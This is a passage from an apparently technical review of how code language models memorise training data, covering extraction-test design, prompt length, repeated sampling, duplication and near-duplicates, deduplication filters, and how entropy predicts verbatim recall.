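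Salerno and colleagues' results show that a rise in score with prompt length is not in itself evidence that a model memorised the tested files. They ran their fine-tuning test on the original models before fine-tuning them, using files filtered to remove near-copies of StarCoder2's training data. On spans with more than three duplicates, the 15-billion-parameter model scored 30.0% with a 100-token prompt and 41.4% with a 250-token prompt. It gained 11.4 points on these files, which it had supposedly never trained on, compared with 9.4 points on its own training data. The smaller models gained 5 to 6 points. This is only a rough check on guessing, because most of the fine-tuning spans that the original models could reproduce were licences, which they had surely seen elsewhere.

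Prompt length can change which model appears to memorise more. After fine-tuning, the 3-billion-parameter StarCoder2 reproduced 63.1% of these spans when prompted with 100 tokens, and the 15-billion-parameter version reproduced 61.0%. With 250 tokens, the smaller model reproduced 81.5% and the larger one 88.8%. But if we subtract what each model could reproduce before fine-tuning, the smaller model shows the larger increase at both lengths, with 36.7 points against 31.0 at 100 tokens and 50.2 against 47.4 at 250.

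### More output

For Yang and colleagues, who count clones in whatever the model writes, the equivalent of prompt length is the amount of text generated. Their best-known result is that 20,000 outputs of 512 tokens from CodeParrot contained 40,125 distinct clones. They repeated the count for other settings:

| Number of outputs | 256 tokens each | 512 tokens each | 1,024 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
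| 5,000 | 9,785 | 14,645 | 22,570 |
| 10,000 | 16,062 | 24,345 | 37,448 |
| 20,000 | 26,420 | 40,125 | 61,787 |

The number of clones depends more on the total amount of text generated than on how it is divided into outputs. Three of the settings each generate about 5.1 million tokens. Of these, 5,000 long outputs yield 22,570 clones, 10,000 medium ones yield 24,345, and 20,000 short ones yield 26,420.

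Yang and colleagues found 40,125 distinct clones in the 20,000 outputs of their main run, and over 8 million in a run of 10 million outputs of 512 tokens each. The larger run had 500 times as many outputs but only about 200 times as many distinct clones, because CodeParrot increasingly repeats clones it has already produced. The average number of distinct clones per output fell from 2.9 over the first 5,000 outputs to 2.0 over 20,000 and about 0.8 over 10 million. The count of 40,125 therefore depends on where Yang and colleagues stopped as well as on what CodeParrot had memorised, and it is comparable only with counts from the same number of outputs of the same length.

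The sampling method also affected the number of distinct clones. CodeParrot chose each token from the k most likely candidates, and Yang and colleagues tried values of k from 5 to 40. The number of distinct clones was highest at k = 10. The model kept producing the same clones at k = 5 and departed from the training data more often at k = 40.

### Several attempts at each snippet

Catal and colleagues gave each model five attempts at each snippet and counted a success if any of them matched. If one attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success is

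1 − (1 − p)^5

If a model has a 1% chance of reproducing a snippet in one attempt, it has a 4.9% chance of reproducing it at least once in five independent attempts. A 10% chance becomes 41%, a 20% chance becomes 67%, and a 50% chance becomes 97%. The increase in percentage points is largest for snippets that the model reproduces occasionally.

We can't convert between a published five-attempt rate and a single-attempt rate without knowing how likely the model is to reproduce each snippet. If a model always reproduces 100 of 1,000 snippets and never reproduces the rest, the rate is 10% with either one attempt or five. If every snippet instead has a 10% chance of being reproduced on each attempt, the rate is still about 10% with one attempt but about 41% with five.

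Researchers can calculate that probability directly. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, proposed doing so instead of recording a single yes or no. The tester feeds the model the prefix together with the true suffix, reads off the probability that the model gave each true token, adjusted for the decoding method, and multiplies them:

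p_z = P(token 1) × P(token 2) × … × P(token 50)

This takes no more computing than generating one output. A snippet counts as extractable with n attempts and probability p if 1 − (1 − p_z)^n is at least p. Rearranged, the number of attempts needed is

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z)

Hayes and colleagues checked the calculation by generating 1,000 outputs for each of 250 Wikipedia passages with the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, a family of openly documented models. The observed frequencies agreed with the formula.

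One of their examples shows how a single greedy output can miss memorised text. Pythia-12B was given a 50-token prefix to continue. The true token ranked first at every position except the 37th, where it ranked second. Greedy decoding chose the wrong token there and never returned to the original text, so an ordinary extraction test records a failure. Random sampling from the 40 most likely tokens at each position reproduces the whole suffix 16.2% of the time. Five attempts would therefore have a 59% chance of producing it at least once, and 17 attempts at least a 95% chance.

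Greedy decoding can extract more memorised text than a single random sample, but Hayes and colleagues found that it underestimates what can be extracted with even a modest number of attempts, and that the shortfall grows with model size and repetition. The choice of decoding method can therefore change how strongly memorisation appears to depend on these two factors.

Carlini and colleagues tried beam search, which follows many partial continuations at once and keeps the most likely one overall. With 100 beams, this raised their measured memorisation rate by just under 2 percentage points on average and by 5.6 at most. The increase is small because the tester still checks only one final answer.

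Repeated attempts also give a model more chances to guess correctly. If a competent model that has never seen a file has a one-in-five chance of writing its next three lines, it will succeed in about two out of three tests that allow five attempts. A lenient match rule, such as CodeBLEU above 0.85, makes a lucky match even more likely. Catal and colleagues' filter therefore matters more in their design than it would in a greedy test with exact matching.

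### Do models memorise code less than prose?

Al-Kaswan and colleagues conclude that code models memorise their training data at a lower rate than models of natural language. Of the code models they tested, CodeGen-16B-Mono reproduced the most, at 47.1% of the code test, while Pythia-6.9B reproduced 72.8% of a similar test for natural language. They had expected the opposite, because code is more structured.

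The models' sizes do not explain the gap. Pythia-6.9B is less than half as large as CodeGen-16B-Mono, and a fairer pairing makes the difference bigger. The developers of CodeGen trained it in stages and released a version after each one. CodeGen-NL had trained on the Pile, the collection from which the prose test comes, and CodeGen-Mono had gone on to train on several programming languages and finally on Python. Both versions exist in the same four sizes:

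| Approximate size | CodeGen-NL on the prose test | CodeGen-Mono on the code test |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 29.5% | 10.1% |
| 2.8 billion | 57.5% | 30.3% |
| 7 billion | 70.8% | 38.2% |
| 16 billion | 77.9% | 47.1% |

The tests themselves are a more serious problem. The prose test came from a public competition in 2023. Its organisers searched the Pile for 150-token sequences that occurred at least five times and kept those that GPT-Neo 1.3B could complete from 100 tokens. Al-Kaswan and colleagues imitated this procedure for code but could not reproduce it exactly.

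Al-Kaswan and colleagues built their code test with a filter model more than twice as large as the one used for the prose test. Larger models can generally complete most of the spans that smaller ones can, plus others, so a larger filter model lets in harder spans. The filter models' own scores fit this explanation. Each could complete every span in its own test from 100 tokens, but with 50 tokens GPT-Neo 1.3B scored 45.6% on prose and CodeGen-2B-Mono scored 30.3% on code. The ratio between these scores is 1.5, almost the same as between 72.8% and 47.1%. Al-Kaswan and colleagues also infer that the code test is harder. That could be because of something about code, or only because of how they built the test.

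The two tests also count duplicates differently. The competition's organisers counted copies in the models' training data, while Al-Kaswan and colleagues counted copies of whole files on GitHub. Some developers, such as CodeParrot's, removed duplicate files before training, so a span with five copies on GitHub may have appeared only once in the training data, which would make a model much less likely to memorise it.

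The organisers also excluded prefixes with more than one continuation. Al-Kaswan and colleagues could not, because they did not have the training data for most of the models. The code test therefore counts it as a failure when a model continues a shared prefix with text from another training file. Carlini and colleagues' results for text with 100 copies show that this can halve the measured rate.

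The prose test may contain code. The Pile includes code as well as books and academic papers, and the organisers searched all of it. Carlini and colleagues found that most of the Pile sequences memorised by every size of GPT-Neo model were unconventional texts, such as code snippets, or heavily repeated ones, such as open-source licences. The test is made of repeated sequences that a fairly small model can complete, so it probably contains many of the same kind. If so, some of the 72.8% is memorised code.

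A model's most recent training also greatly affects the comparison between prose and code. The 2.8-billion-parameter CodeGen-NL scored 57.5% on the prose test and 7.7% on the code test. CodeGen-Mono, at the same size, scored 20.2% on prose and 30.3% on code. Anyone who tested only CodeGen-Mono would conclude that models memorise code more than prose.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues give two possible reasons for their result. One is the missing check on continuations, and the other is that models might memorise less code because its structure lets them learn general patterns instead. The second may be true, but these two tests cannot show it. A better experiment would use a single model trained on both code and prose, choose snippets of each that appear equally often in the training data, and do without a filter model. Until someone runs it, the claim that models memorise code less than prose is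 unproven.

### Which comparisons are sound

The safest comparisons are within one study and change one thing at a time. For example, StarCoder2-15B's rates with 100 and 250 tokens of prompt are comparable because the model, spans, decoding and match rule are the same. CodeParrot can also be compared with its smaller version, because both were trained on the same files. Al-Kaswan and colleagues' test can show how memorisation changes with model size within the CodeGen-Mono family, but it is weak evidence of how that family compares with InCoder.

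Memorisation rates from different studies can mislead when compared directly. StarCoder2-15B scored 54.9% and CodeGen-16B-Mono 47.1%, but we can't say which would score higher on a common test. The models are about the same size, and both were tested with greedy decoding, exact matching and 50-token targets. However, StarCoder2 was given 250 tokens of prompt and CodeGen 50. StarCoder2 also continued Java spans chosen because they were duplicated, while CodeGen continued Python spans that another CodeGen model had already completed.

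Even within a study, small differences can be due to chance. A rate near 50% on 1,000 snippets has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way. The 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of StarCoder2 effectively tied with 100 tokens, at 38.9% and 39.5%.

Comparing two models on the same test also doesn't show how much of either score is memorisation. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that a valid claim of memorisation needs a second set of texts, similar to the first in source, format and length, on which the model did not train. The tester runs the same procedure on both sets. Because the model cannot have memorised the second set, its score there shows how much it can achieve by prediction alone.

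They turn this into a formal test. Suppose there are N such control texts, and each text has a score, such as the probability that the model reproduces it. For a training text s, the tester computes

p(s) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

If s scores higher than all of 99 controls, p(s) is 1/100. A tester who calls a text memorised only when p(s) is at most 1% will wrongly do so for no more than 1% of texts outside the training data, provided that those texts resemble the controls.

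Correcting for predictable text can make a large difference when targets are short. On Wikipedia passages, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model reproduced 7.54% of 10-token endings from its training data, but also 1.84% of endings from passages outside it. About 24% of the apparent memorisation was therefore predictable text. Cooper and colleagues did not test code, and the share could well be higher for routine snippets.

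Suitable controls are harder to find for code than for prose. A repository created after a model's training ended can still contain old licences, copied libraries and generated set-up files, whereas a Wikipedia article written after that date is mostly new text. Salerno and colleagues' fine-tuning files had passed a filter for near-copies of StarCoder2's training data, yet the 15-billion-parameter model could complete 30% of the repeated spans before fine-tuning. Using those spans as controls would subtract memorised licences along with predictable code, and so underestimate memorisation.

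## How repetition in the training data affects memorisation

Most studies find that models reproduce frequent code more than rare code, but "frequent" can mean several things. The invented function `should_retry` from the earlier example could recur in a training set in any of these ways:

| What recurs | How it happens | How a filter could find it |
|---|---|---|
| A whole file | Someone forks the repository | Compare a checksum of every file |
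| A span inside different files | Someone pastes the function into another project | Search for repeated strings of, say, 50 tokens |
| A near-duplicate | Someone pastes the function and renames its variables | Measure how many short runs of tokens two texts share |
| The same meaning | Someone writes the same retry rule from scratch | Compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about |

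A filter for one kind of repetition usually leaves the others in place, just as copyright notices survive the removal of duplicate files.

### What each copy does to the model

Each copy of a text adds another training step towards the same continuation. The size of the step follows from the penalty, −log P(true token). Its gradient, meaning how fast the penalty changes as each score z changes, is

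∂(−log P_true) / ∂z_true = P_true − 1

∂(−log P_true) / ∂z_i = P_i, for every other token i

Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the true token's score in proportion to 1 − P_true and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability.

Suppose that in the example list `[2, 3, 5, 11, 19]`, the model initially gives `11` a probability of 12% and `8` a probability of 88% after `2, 3, 5`, and that each step changes the scores by exactly the amounts above. One copy of the file raises the probability of `11` to 44%, a second to 71% and a third to 81%. Greedy decoding would still write `8` after one copy, but `11` after two. A single extra copy can therefore turn a failed extraction test into an exact match. Later copies change the probabilities less because there is less left to correct.

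In real training, each step also changes weights that the model uses for other text, and training on files that contain `2, 3, 5, 8` between copies moves the weights in the opposite direction. Training for several epochs has much the same effect as including several copies of a file, since a file that occurs once contributes three steps over three epochs.

### Recall by number of copies

The clearest measurement for code comes from the fine-tuning test by Salerno and colleagues, which used 1,000 spans at each of four levels of duplication and kept the model, prompt length and decoding the same. The table below shows the share of spans that the fine-tuned StarCoder2-3B reproduced when given 100 tokens of prompt. The last column gives the odds, the share reproduced divided by the share not reproduced.

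| Occurrences in the fine-tuning data | Exact match rate | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 23.7% | 0.31 |
| 3 | 45.1% | 0.82 |
| More than 3 | 63.1% | 1.71 |

The steps between these rates are 18 points or more, far too large to be due to chance.

StarCoder2-3B could already reproduce some of these spans before fine-tuning, including 26.4% of those in the most repeated group. Fine-tuning raised that rate by 36.7 percentage points. This gain is larger than the total rate of 23.7% for spans that occurred twice, so what the model could already reproduce doesn't explain the whole trend.

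The groups may differ in more than repetition, because programmers choose what to copy and the code they copy often may be simpler. To isolate the effect of repetition, experimenters have to choose which texts to repeat. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) did this in *Mosaic Memory*, using ordinary text instead of code. They generated 100 artificial passages of 100 tokens each, all about equally hard to predict, and inserted one into each of 100 public-domain books. They then fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books for one epoch and tested whether they could use its probabilities to distinguish these passages from 100 similar ones outside the training data.

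The measure was the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen training passage scores as more familiar than a randomly chosen outside passage. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.59 when the training data contained one copy of each passage and 0.90 when it contained ten. The passages were the same in both cases, so repetition must have caused the rise. This test is easier to pass than an extraction test, because a model can retain a trace of a passage without being able to reproduce it.

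Carlini and colleagues measured sequences that appeared between 2 and 900 times in the pre-training data. The share that could be extracted rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies, so each doubling added a similar number of percentage points. In rare cases, models reproduced sequences that had only a few copies.

The number of copies does not determine the memorisation rate by itself. For sequences with about 100 copies, Carlini and colleagues report memorisation rates of 15.8% in one test and 53.6% in another with a different set-up, while StarCoder2-3B reached 45.1% with three copies. Salerno and colleagues trained that model for three epochs, so three copies amounted to nine exposures, all in a small dataset at the end of training. In pre-training, a hundred copies are scattered through hundreds of gigabytes of other text. The pre-training results therefore do not show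 that code with three copies is safe.

More copies of a sequence in the training data don't always make a model more likely to recall it. Carlini and colleagues tested T5, a family of models that fill in blanks instead of continuing a text. T5 correctly filled in at least 6.2% of sequences with 138 to 158 copies in the training data, but less than 5.1% of those with 159 to 196. They found that the less repeated group consisted mainly of whitespace, which is easy to predict.

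### How to read an odds ratio

Catal and colleagues express the effect of frequency as an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of memorisation change when frequency rises by one unit. They report statistically significant ratios of 3.17 "for snippet types" and 8.91 "for code types". The labels probably refer to two analyses, one across their four broad categories (licences, documentation, code and data structures) and the other across six kinds of code statement, such as imports and control flow.

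Suppose a model has a 2% chance of reproducing a snippet. The odds are 0.02 / 0.98, or 0.0204. Multiplying by an odds ratio of 3.17 gives 0.0647, and converting back with odds / (1 + odds) gives a probability of 6.1%. With a ratio of 8.91, the probability is 15.4%. If the probability starts at 50%, the same ratios raise it to 76% and 90%. An odds ratio of 8.91 therefore doesn't mean that a frequent snippet is 8.91 times as likely to be memorised, although the odds ratio is close to the ratio of probabilities when memorisation is rare.

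The paper does not define one unit of frequency. If it is one extra copy, a ratio of 3.17 means that a snippet with a 2% chance of being memorised at one copy has a 39% chance at four. If it is a doubling of the count, the snippet needs eight copies to reach 39%. If it is a standard deviation, the number of copies needed depends on how much the counts vary in the dataset.

The choice of unit matters for the rates from Salerno and colleagues. The second copy multiplied the odds by 6.0 and the third by only 2.6, so a single ratio per copy would describe neither step well. The ratios per doubling are 6.0 and 5.3, which is much closer to constant, though two steps are too few to settle the shape of the curve.

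It is also unclear whether Catal and colleagues controlled for entropy when they estimated the effect of frequency. If frequent snippets tend to be simple and the analysis did not account for this, some of the apparent effect of frequency is an effect of simplicity. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and because memorisation rates were low, the ratios may depend on a modest number of memorised snippets. The ratios are reasonable evidence that frequency affects memorisation, but they are a poor estimate of how much each further copy adds.

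Catal and colleagues removed exact and near-duplicate files from their fine-tuning data, so the remaining repetition must have been mostly shorter spans in files that otherwise differed. This was apparently enough to affect memorisation.

### Frequency in the output

Yang and colleagues counted how often each memorised fragment occurred in CodeParrot's training data and in the text that CodeParrot generated. The rank correlation between the two counts was 0.804, where 1 would mean that the fragments ranked in exactly the same order on both counts.

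This calculation covers only fragments that CodeParrot produced at least once. A fragment with 500 copies in the training data that never appeared in the output would not lower the correlation. The 0.804 therefore applies only to how often the model repeats the fragments it does reproduce, and we can't use it to estimate how likely a fragment with a given number of copies is to be reproduced at all.

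We should also expect a high correlation from a well-trained model. The main runs gave CodeParrot no prompt, so it wrote files from the beginning. If 1% of the training files open with a given notice, a model that has learned what files look like should open about 1% of its own files with it. The result fits the idea that repetition drives memorisation, but it would be weak support without the tests that start from training snippets.

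### How much a near-duplicate counts

If a near-duplicate reinforces memorisation almost as well as an exact copy, counting only exact copies understates how often a model trained on a text. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much near-duplicates contribute to memorisation in four models, including GPT-Neo 1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B. For each artificial 100-token passage, they flipped a coin to decide whether to insert the passage and a group of altered versions into the training data. They then continued training the model and computed the AUC for the original passages, as in their earlier study.

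They then repeated the training with one exact copy, two exact copies and so on, to find how many would give the same AUC. Dividing that number by the number of near-duplicates gives ρ, the number of exact copies that have the same effect as one near-duplicate. If ten near-duplicates have the same effect as 6.5 exact copies, for example, ρ is 0.65.

| Change to the 100-token passage | Worth in exact copies (ρ) |
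|---|---|
| 10 tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| One random token inserted between blocks of 20 | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens inserted between blocks of 20 | 0.70 |
| Order reversed for 10% of token pairs | About 0.53 |
| Paraphrased by another language model | 0.13 to 0.34 |

The first two rows give ranges across models, and the others are for GPT-Neo only. Shilov and colleagues also measured how closely the models reproduced the passages under greedy decoding, and found that near-duplicates contributed similar amounts to this measure.

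The study did not use source code, but some of these changes resemble what happens to code. Programmers put the same licence text behind `#` in Python and `//` in Java, which is like inserting an extra token every line or so. A search for exact 50-token matches would treat the two versions as different, but a model could well learn from both. If code behaves like the artificial passages, lightly edited versions of a file should increase memorisation almost as much as exact copies, which bears on the question Chopra left open about version histories.

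Near-duplicates also complicate the earlier results. Shilov and colleagues found in 2024 that almost 30% of repeated sequences in the Pile, GPT-Neo's training data, had at least one near-duplicate with no more than four tokens replaced. For 10% of them, there were as many near-duplicates as exact copies. A sequence that Carlini and colleagues list with 50 copies may therefore have affected the model as much as one with many more. This makes the number of copies at any point on the curve less certain, though it doesn't overturn the upward trend.

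Shared meaning contributed much less to memorisation than shared tokens. When Shilov and colleagues replaced 10 tokens in a passage, ρ was 0.54 with random tokens and 0.65 with words that fitted the context. Replacing 15 tokens with fitting words lowered ρ to 0.52. Paraphrases kept the meaning of the whole passage, but the best of them had only about the same effect as a copy with 20 tokens replaced by random ones. Paraphrases that shared more four-token runs with the original had a higher ρ, so even their modest effect may come mostly from shared wording. All four models were small, and Shilov and colleagues caution that larger models trained from scratch might retain more of the meaning.

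### Same text and same meaning in code

For code, the best evidence on this distinction comes from *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*. Meeus and colleagues searched the late-stage training data of OLMo-3-32B and counted both kinds of duplicate for each function they tested.

To find textual near-duplicates, they split functions into runs of five tokens and computed the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct runs that two functions share divided by the number that occur in either. They required at least 0.4. Two functions with 100 distinct runs each would have to share 58. For semantic duplicates, they required a similarity of at least 0.9 between the functions' embeddings and left out any pair that already counted as textual. The averages for Python were as follows:

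| Functions tested | Textual near-duplicates | Semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Model reproduced the text closely | 4.76 | 54.66 |
| Model reproduced only the behaviour | 0.89 | 83.17 |
| All others | 0.22 | 13.78 |

The functions that the model reproduced closely had over twenty times as many textual near-duplicates as the remaining functions. They also had four times as many semantic duplicates, probably because functions that people copy a lot also tend to be ones that people often write from scratch. The higher number of semantic duplicates therefore may not mean that shared meaning helps a model recall text.

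Meeus and colleagues separated them with a logistic regression, a model of the odds that includes both counts at once:

log(odds of a close textual match) = β_0 + β_text × textual duplicates + β_sem × semantic duplicates

The counts of textual and semantic duplicates are both in standard deviations, so raising e to the power of a coefficient gives the odds ratio for an increase of one standard deviation. For Python, the coefficient for textual duplicates (β_text) was 0.68, so one standard deviation more textual duplicates roughly doubled the odds of a close match (a ratio of 1.97). The coefficient for semantic duplicates was 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. Across Python, C, Java, Rust and Go, the ratio for textual duplicates ranged from 1.4 to 2.4. Semantic duplicates had a detectable effect on close matches only in Java, with a ratio of 1.13.

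The pattern reverses for functions whose behaviour the model reproduced in different words. Semantic duplicates raised the odds of this kind of reproduction in all five languages, with ratios between about 1.2 and 1.4, while textual duplicates made little or no difference. Training on many different versions of one rule seems to teach a model the rule without any particular wording. For verbatim recall, "frequent" code means code whose tokens recur, so including semantic duplicates in the count would be misleading.

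These ratios look smaller than the 3.17 and 8.91 from Catal and colleagues, but the units may well differ, so the comparison means little. The link between duplicates and matching output is strong, but the regression does not show how much of it arose from the late-stage copies, because the analysis counts every function that the later checkpoint reproduced, including those that the earlier checkpoint could also reproduce.

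### Why removing duplicates can fail

Removing duplicates before training reduces memorisation, up to a point. Carlini and colleagues compared three models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on different versions of a collection of web pages called C4. One version was unfiltered, one left out near-duplicate pages, and one left out repeated strings of 50 tokens. The model trained without repeated strings reproduced 1.2% of the sequences that had fewer than 35 copies in the unfiltered collection, while the model trained on everything reproduced 3.6%.

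Filtering out duplicates stopped helping for sequences with more than about 100 copies. Sequences with at least 408 copies in the original collection were significantly easier to extract than less repeated ones, even from the models trained on filtered data. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the filters missed some of the duplicates.

Later counts by Shilov and colleagues make that explanation plausible. They examined SlimPajama, a collection of 627 billion tokens whose developers had removed about half of the original data by discarding near-identical documents. More than 700,000 sequences still occurred at least 1,000 times each, because documents that differ overall can share passages. Among 100 sequences with about 1,000 exact copies each, Shilov and colleagues found that a sequence also had, on average, about 4,000 near-duplicates within 14 token edits. One source was a series of Wikipedia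 articles on French communes, which follow a template and differ in little more than the name and a few facts.

Deleting repeated 50-token strings would remove many of these, but about 2,500 near-duplicates within 20 edits of each sequence would remain. Each near-duplicate at that distance has at least 0.3 times the effect of an exact copy on memorisation. If the effects add up, which nobody has tested for such large numbers, together they would have about the same effect as 750 exact copies. A filter could therefore delete every exact copy of a heavily repeated text and still leave most of what causes the model to memorise it.

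Pythia offers a test on released models. Its developers trained one version on the Pile and another on the Pile after removing near-duplicate documents. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that the two reproduced nearly equal shares of their prose test. That might look like evidence that repetition matters less than the other studies suggest, but there are several other explanations:

- The filter worked on whole documents. If the copies of a test sequence sat in documents that otherwise differed, the filter would have left them alone.
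- Because the organisers selected the test sequences with GPT-Neo 1.3B, the test favours very heavily repeated text, for which filtering did not help on C4 either.
- The developers trained both versions on about 300 billion tokens. The filtered collection was smaller, so the model went through it about one and a half times, which put back some of the repetition.
- Some of the sequences may be so predictable that a model can complete them whether or not it trained on many copies.

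Counting how often each test sequence still occurs in the filtered Pile would do much to distinguish between these explanations. If most sequences kept nearly all their copies, the near-equal rates would show only that the filter missed the relevant duplicates.

The OPT models, however, may be evidence that removing duplicates reduces memorisation. Their developers deduplicated the training data, which overlaps with the Pile, and even the 66-billion-parameter model reproduced a smaller share of the tested Pile sequences than the smallest GPT-Neo, which has 125 million parameters. Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether careful filtering explains this or whether OPT's training data contained less of the tested text.

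Shilov and colleagues note that a stricter filter, which deletes repeated strings as short as 20 tokens, would remove more of the influential near-duplicates but could also break up documents and throw away useful data. The problem is probably worse for code, where 20 tokens is little more than a line. Such a filter would delete common import statements and function headers, so many of the remaining files would no longer run. Meeus and colleagues suggest also filtering by meaning to reduce recall of a function's behaviour, though they did not train a model on data filtered this way. Their regression gives little reason to expect filtering by meaning to reduce verbatim recall much further.

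## Why predictable, low-entropy code is reproduced more easily

Repetition makes code more predictable to a model trained on it. In the earlier example, three copies of a file raised the probability of the token `11` from 12% to 81%. Other code is predictable before the model has trained on it, because it follows a pattern that thousands of files share. Catal and colleagues found that models memorise such simple snippets more often than complex ones. Some of that result could come from models guessing the code correctly instead of recalling it. To judge how much, we need to know what "simple" means and how a test scores code that a model could complete without having memorised it.

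### Three measures of predictability

Researchers use the word "entropy" for several different quantities. Shannon entropy describes a source, meaning a process that produces symbols with certain probabilities. It is the average information per symbol, in bits:

H = −Σ p(x) × log2 p(x)

Suppose a setting is `True` in 90% of projects and `False` in the rest. The entropy of this source is 0.47 bits. One project's file has no Shannon entropy of its own, because it shows a single outcome and not the probabilities behind it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) uses compression for this reason.

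Compression entropy is the number of bits a general-purpose compressor uses to encode one snippet. Both gzip and zlib replace a repeated string with a pointer to its earlier occurrence and give common characters shorter codes.

A token's surprisal is −log2 P(token), where P is the probability a particular model gives the token after reading the tokens before it. If a model has learned the right probabilities for the setting above, `True` has a surprisal of 0.15 bits and `False` has 3.3. Surprisal is also a kind of compressed size because, as Álvarez Lucendo (2026) explains in *Understanding Memorization in Large Language Models*, a language model can serve as a compressor that uses about −log2 p bits for a token to which it gave probability p. Unlike gzip, this compressor starts with everything the model has learned.

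The measures can differ widely for the same text, such as the MIT licence. The licence is a little over 1,000 characters long. It contains little repetition, so gzip shrinks it by less than half, to very roughly 5,000 bits. A model trained on thousands of copies might give each of the licence's 200 or so tokens a probability of 99%, for a total surprisal of about 3 bits.

| Text | Size under gzip | Surprisal, text never seen | Surprisal, text seen often |
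|---|---|---|---|
| A long row of zeros | Very small | Low after the first few | Low |
| Powers of two up to a million | Fairly large, few repeats | Low after the first few | Low |
| MIT licence | Moderate | Moderate | Almost none |
| Random 40-character key | Large | Very high | Almost none |

Catal and colleagues measured complexity with gzip, which is crude for 100-token snippets (about 400 bytes, at four bytes per token). Gzip adds at least 18 bytes of fixed overhead, which matters little for ordinary code but makes up most of the compressed size of a very repetitive snippet. A bigger problem is that gzip finds repeats only within the snippet. It will score a block of familiar import statements as fairly complex if each line names a different library, although any Python model could easily predict many of the lines.

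### How surprisal determines exact recall

The surprisals of successive tokens add up. If a suffix has a total surprisal of S bits, the chance that plain sampling reproduces it exactly is

2^(−S)

This is the probability p_z that Hayes and colleagues calculate, expressed in bits. For a suffix of 50 tokens, small differences per token have a large effect:

| Average surprisal per token | Probability per token | Total surprisal | Chance in one attempt | Chance in five attempts |
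|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 bits | 98.6% | 1 bit | 1 in 2 | 97% |
| 0.1 bits | 93.3% | 5 bits | 1 in 32 | 15% |
| 0.2 bits | 87.1% | 10 bits | 1 in 1,024 | 0.5% |
| 1 bit | 50% | 50 bits | 1 in 10^15 | Practically none |

Predictable code takes less training to reproduce because the model already assigns it a higher probability. Suppose that before a model trains on a file, one suffix has a surprisal of 10 bits (a probability of 2⁻¹⁰) and another has 60. To give each suffix a 50% chance of being generated, training has to reduce its surprisal to 1 bit, which means removing 9 bits from the first and 59 from the second. A few copies in the training data may be enough for the first suffix and far too few for the second, even though the model learns something from the file in both cases.

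Whether greedy decoding reproduces a suffix also depends on how surprisal is spread over its tokens. If 10 bits are spread evenly, every true token has a probability of 87%, and greedy decoding reproduces the whole suffix. If a single token accounts for all 10 bits, its probability is about 0.1%, and greedy decoding picks a different token. Plain sampling reproduces the suffix about once in a thousand attempts in both cases.

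The sampling settings that Catal and colleagues used often behave like greedy decoding. A temperature of 0.6 raises the probability of any token at 86% or more to above 95%, and the top-p cut at 95% then removes all the alternatives, so the model always picks that token. Under these settings, recall depends on the few hard-to-predict tokens in a snippet, such as an unusual name or number.

Examples from Carlini and colleagues fit this account. Their 6-billion-parameter model correctly continued several sequences that occurred only two or three times in its training data. One was C++ code that lists the types of a graphics language in order. The prompt contained `dmat2`, and the continuation repeated the same statement for `dmat3` and `dmat4`. Another was a Boston Consulting Group notice that occurred three times. It opens with text specific to the company, then gives an equal-opportunity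 statement like those many employers publish, so the model had probably trained on similar wording far more than three times.

The same model failed to reproduce some sequences that had thousands of copies. One was a catalogue record for the painter J. M. W. Turner, which occurred 3,030 times. The model wrote the right field names and artist but gave the record's number as 604 instead of 558. Presumably other records for Turner began the same way, so the prompt did not determine which number came next. In a PHP error message with 3,556 copies, the model continued the standard warning but then named the wrong file. Repetition makes the shared part of a template predictable, but it helps much less in predicting the details that vary from copy to copy.

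Carlini and colleagues picked these examples by hand, so we cannot use them to estimate how common either case is. But the examples show that the number of copies is a poor guide to recall unless we also know how hard the text is to predict.

### The odds ratios for code

Catal and colleagues provide the most direct figures for code. They report statistically significant odds ratios for gzip entropy of 0.60 "for snippet types" and 0.38 "for code types". A ratio below 1 means that snippets with higher entropy are less likely to be memorised. If a snippet has a 2% chance of being memorised, one more unit of entropy lowers that chance to 1.2% with the first ratio and 0.8% with the second. From 50%, the chance falls to 38% or 28%.

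The paper does not define the unit for entropy or for frequency. The entropy unit is unlikely to be a byte of compressed size, because ten extra bytes would cut the odds to 0.6% of their earlier value even with the milder ratio. Bits per character or a standard deviation is more plausible. If both predictors are in standard deviations, frequency has the stronger effect. A one-unit drop in entropy multiplies the odds by 1.7 or 2.6, while a one-unit rise in frequency multiplies them by 3.2 or 8.9.

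The measure also seems to cover the whole snippet, although the model receives the first half as its prompt. A snippet with an intricate first half and a routine second half would count as complex, even though the part that the model must write is easy. This and the limits of gzip on short text add noise of a kind that usually makes an effect look weaker than it is. CodeBLEU's leniency towards conventional code makes the effect look stronger.

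### The Entropy-Memorization Law

While Catal and colleagues studied a small fine-tuning set, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025; not the OpenCoder developers) looked for a general relationship between entropy and memorisation in pre-training data in *Entropy-Memorization Law*. They drew 240,000 sequences from the training data of OLMo-1B, about 18% of them code, and 300,000 from that of OLMo-2-7B, about 2% of them code. Each model received 100 tokens and generated the next 50. They then measured the edit distance, in tokens, between this output and the true text. A distance of 0 is an exact match, and 50 means the output has essentially nothing in common with the original.

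They also discarded sequences in which the answer largely repeated the prompt, because a model can copy a long web address from the prompt without having memorised it.

A first measure of entropy, calculated from how often each token occurred within a 50-token continuation, had a correlation of only 0.58 with edit distance. Fifty tokens are too few for this calculation, because any continuation with no repeated token gets the maximum of 5.6 bits, whether it is a famous sentence or a random jumble.

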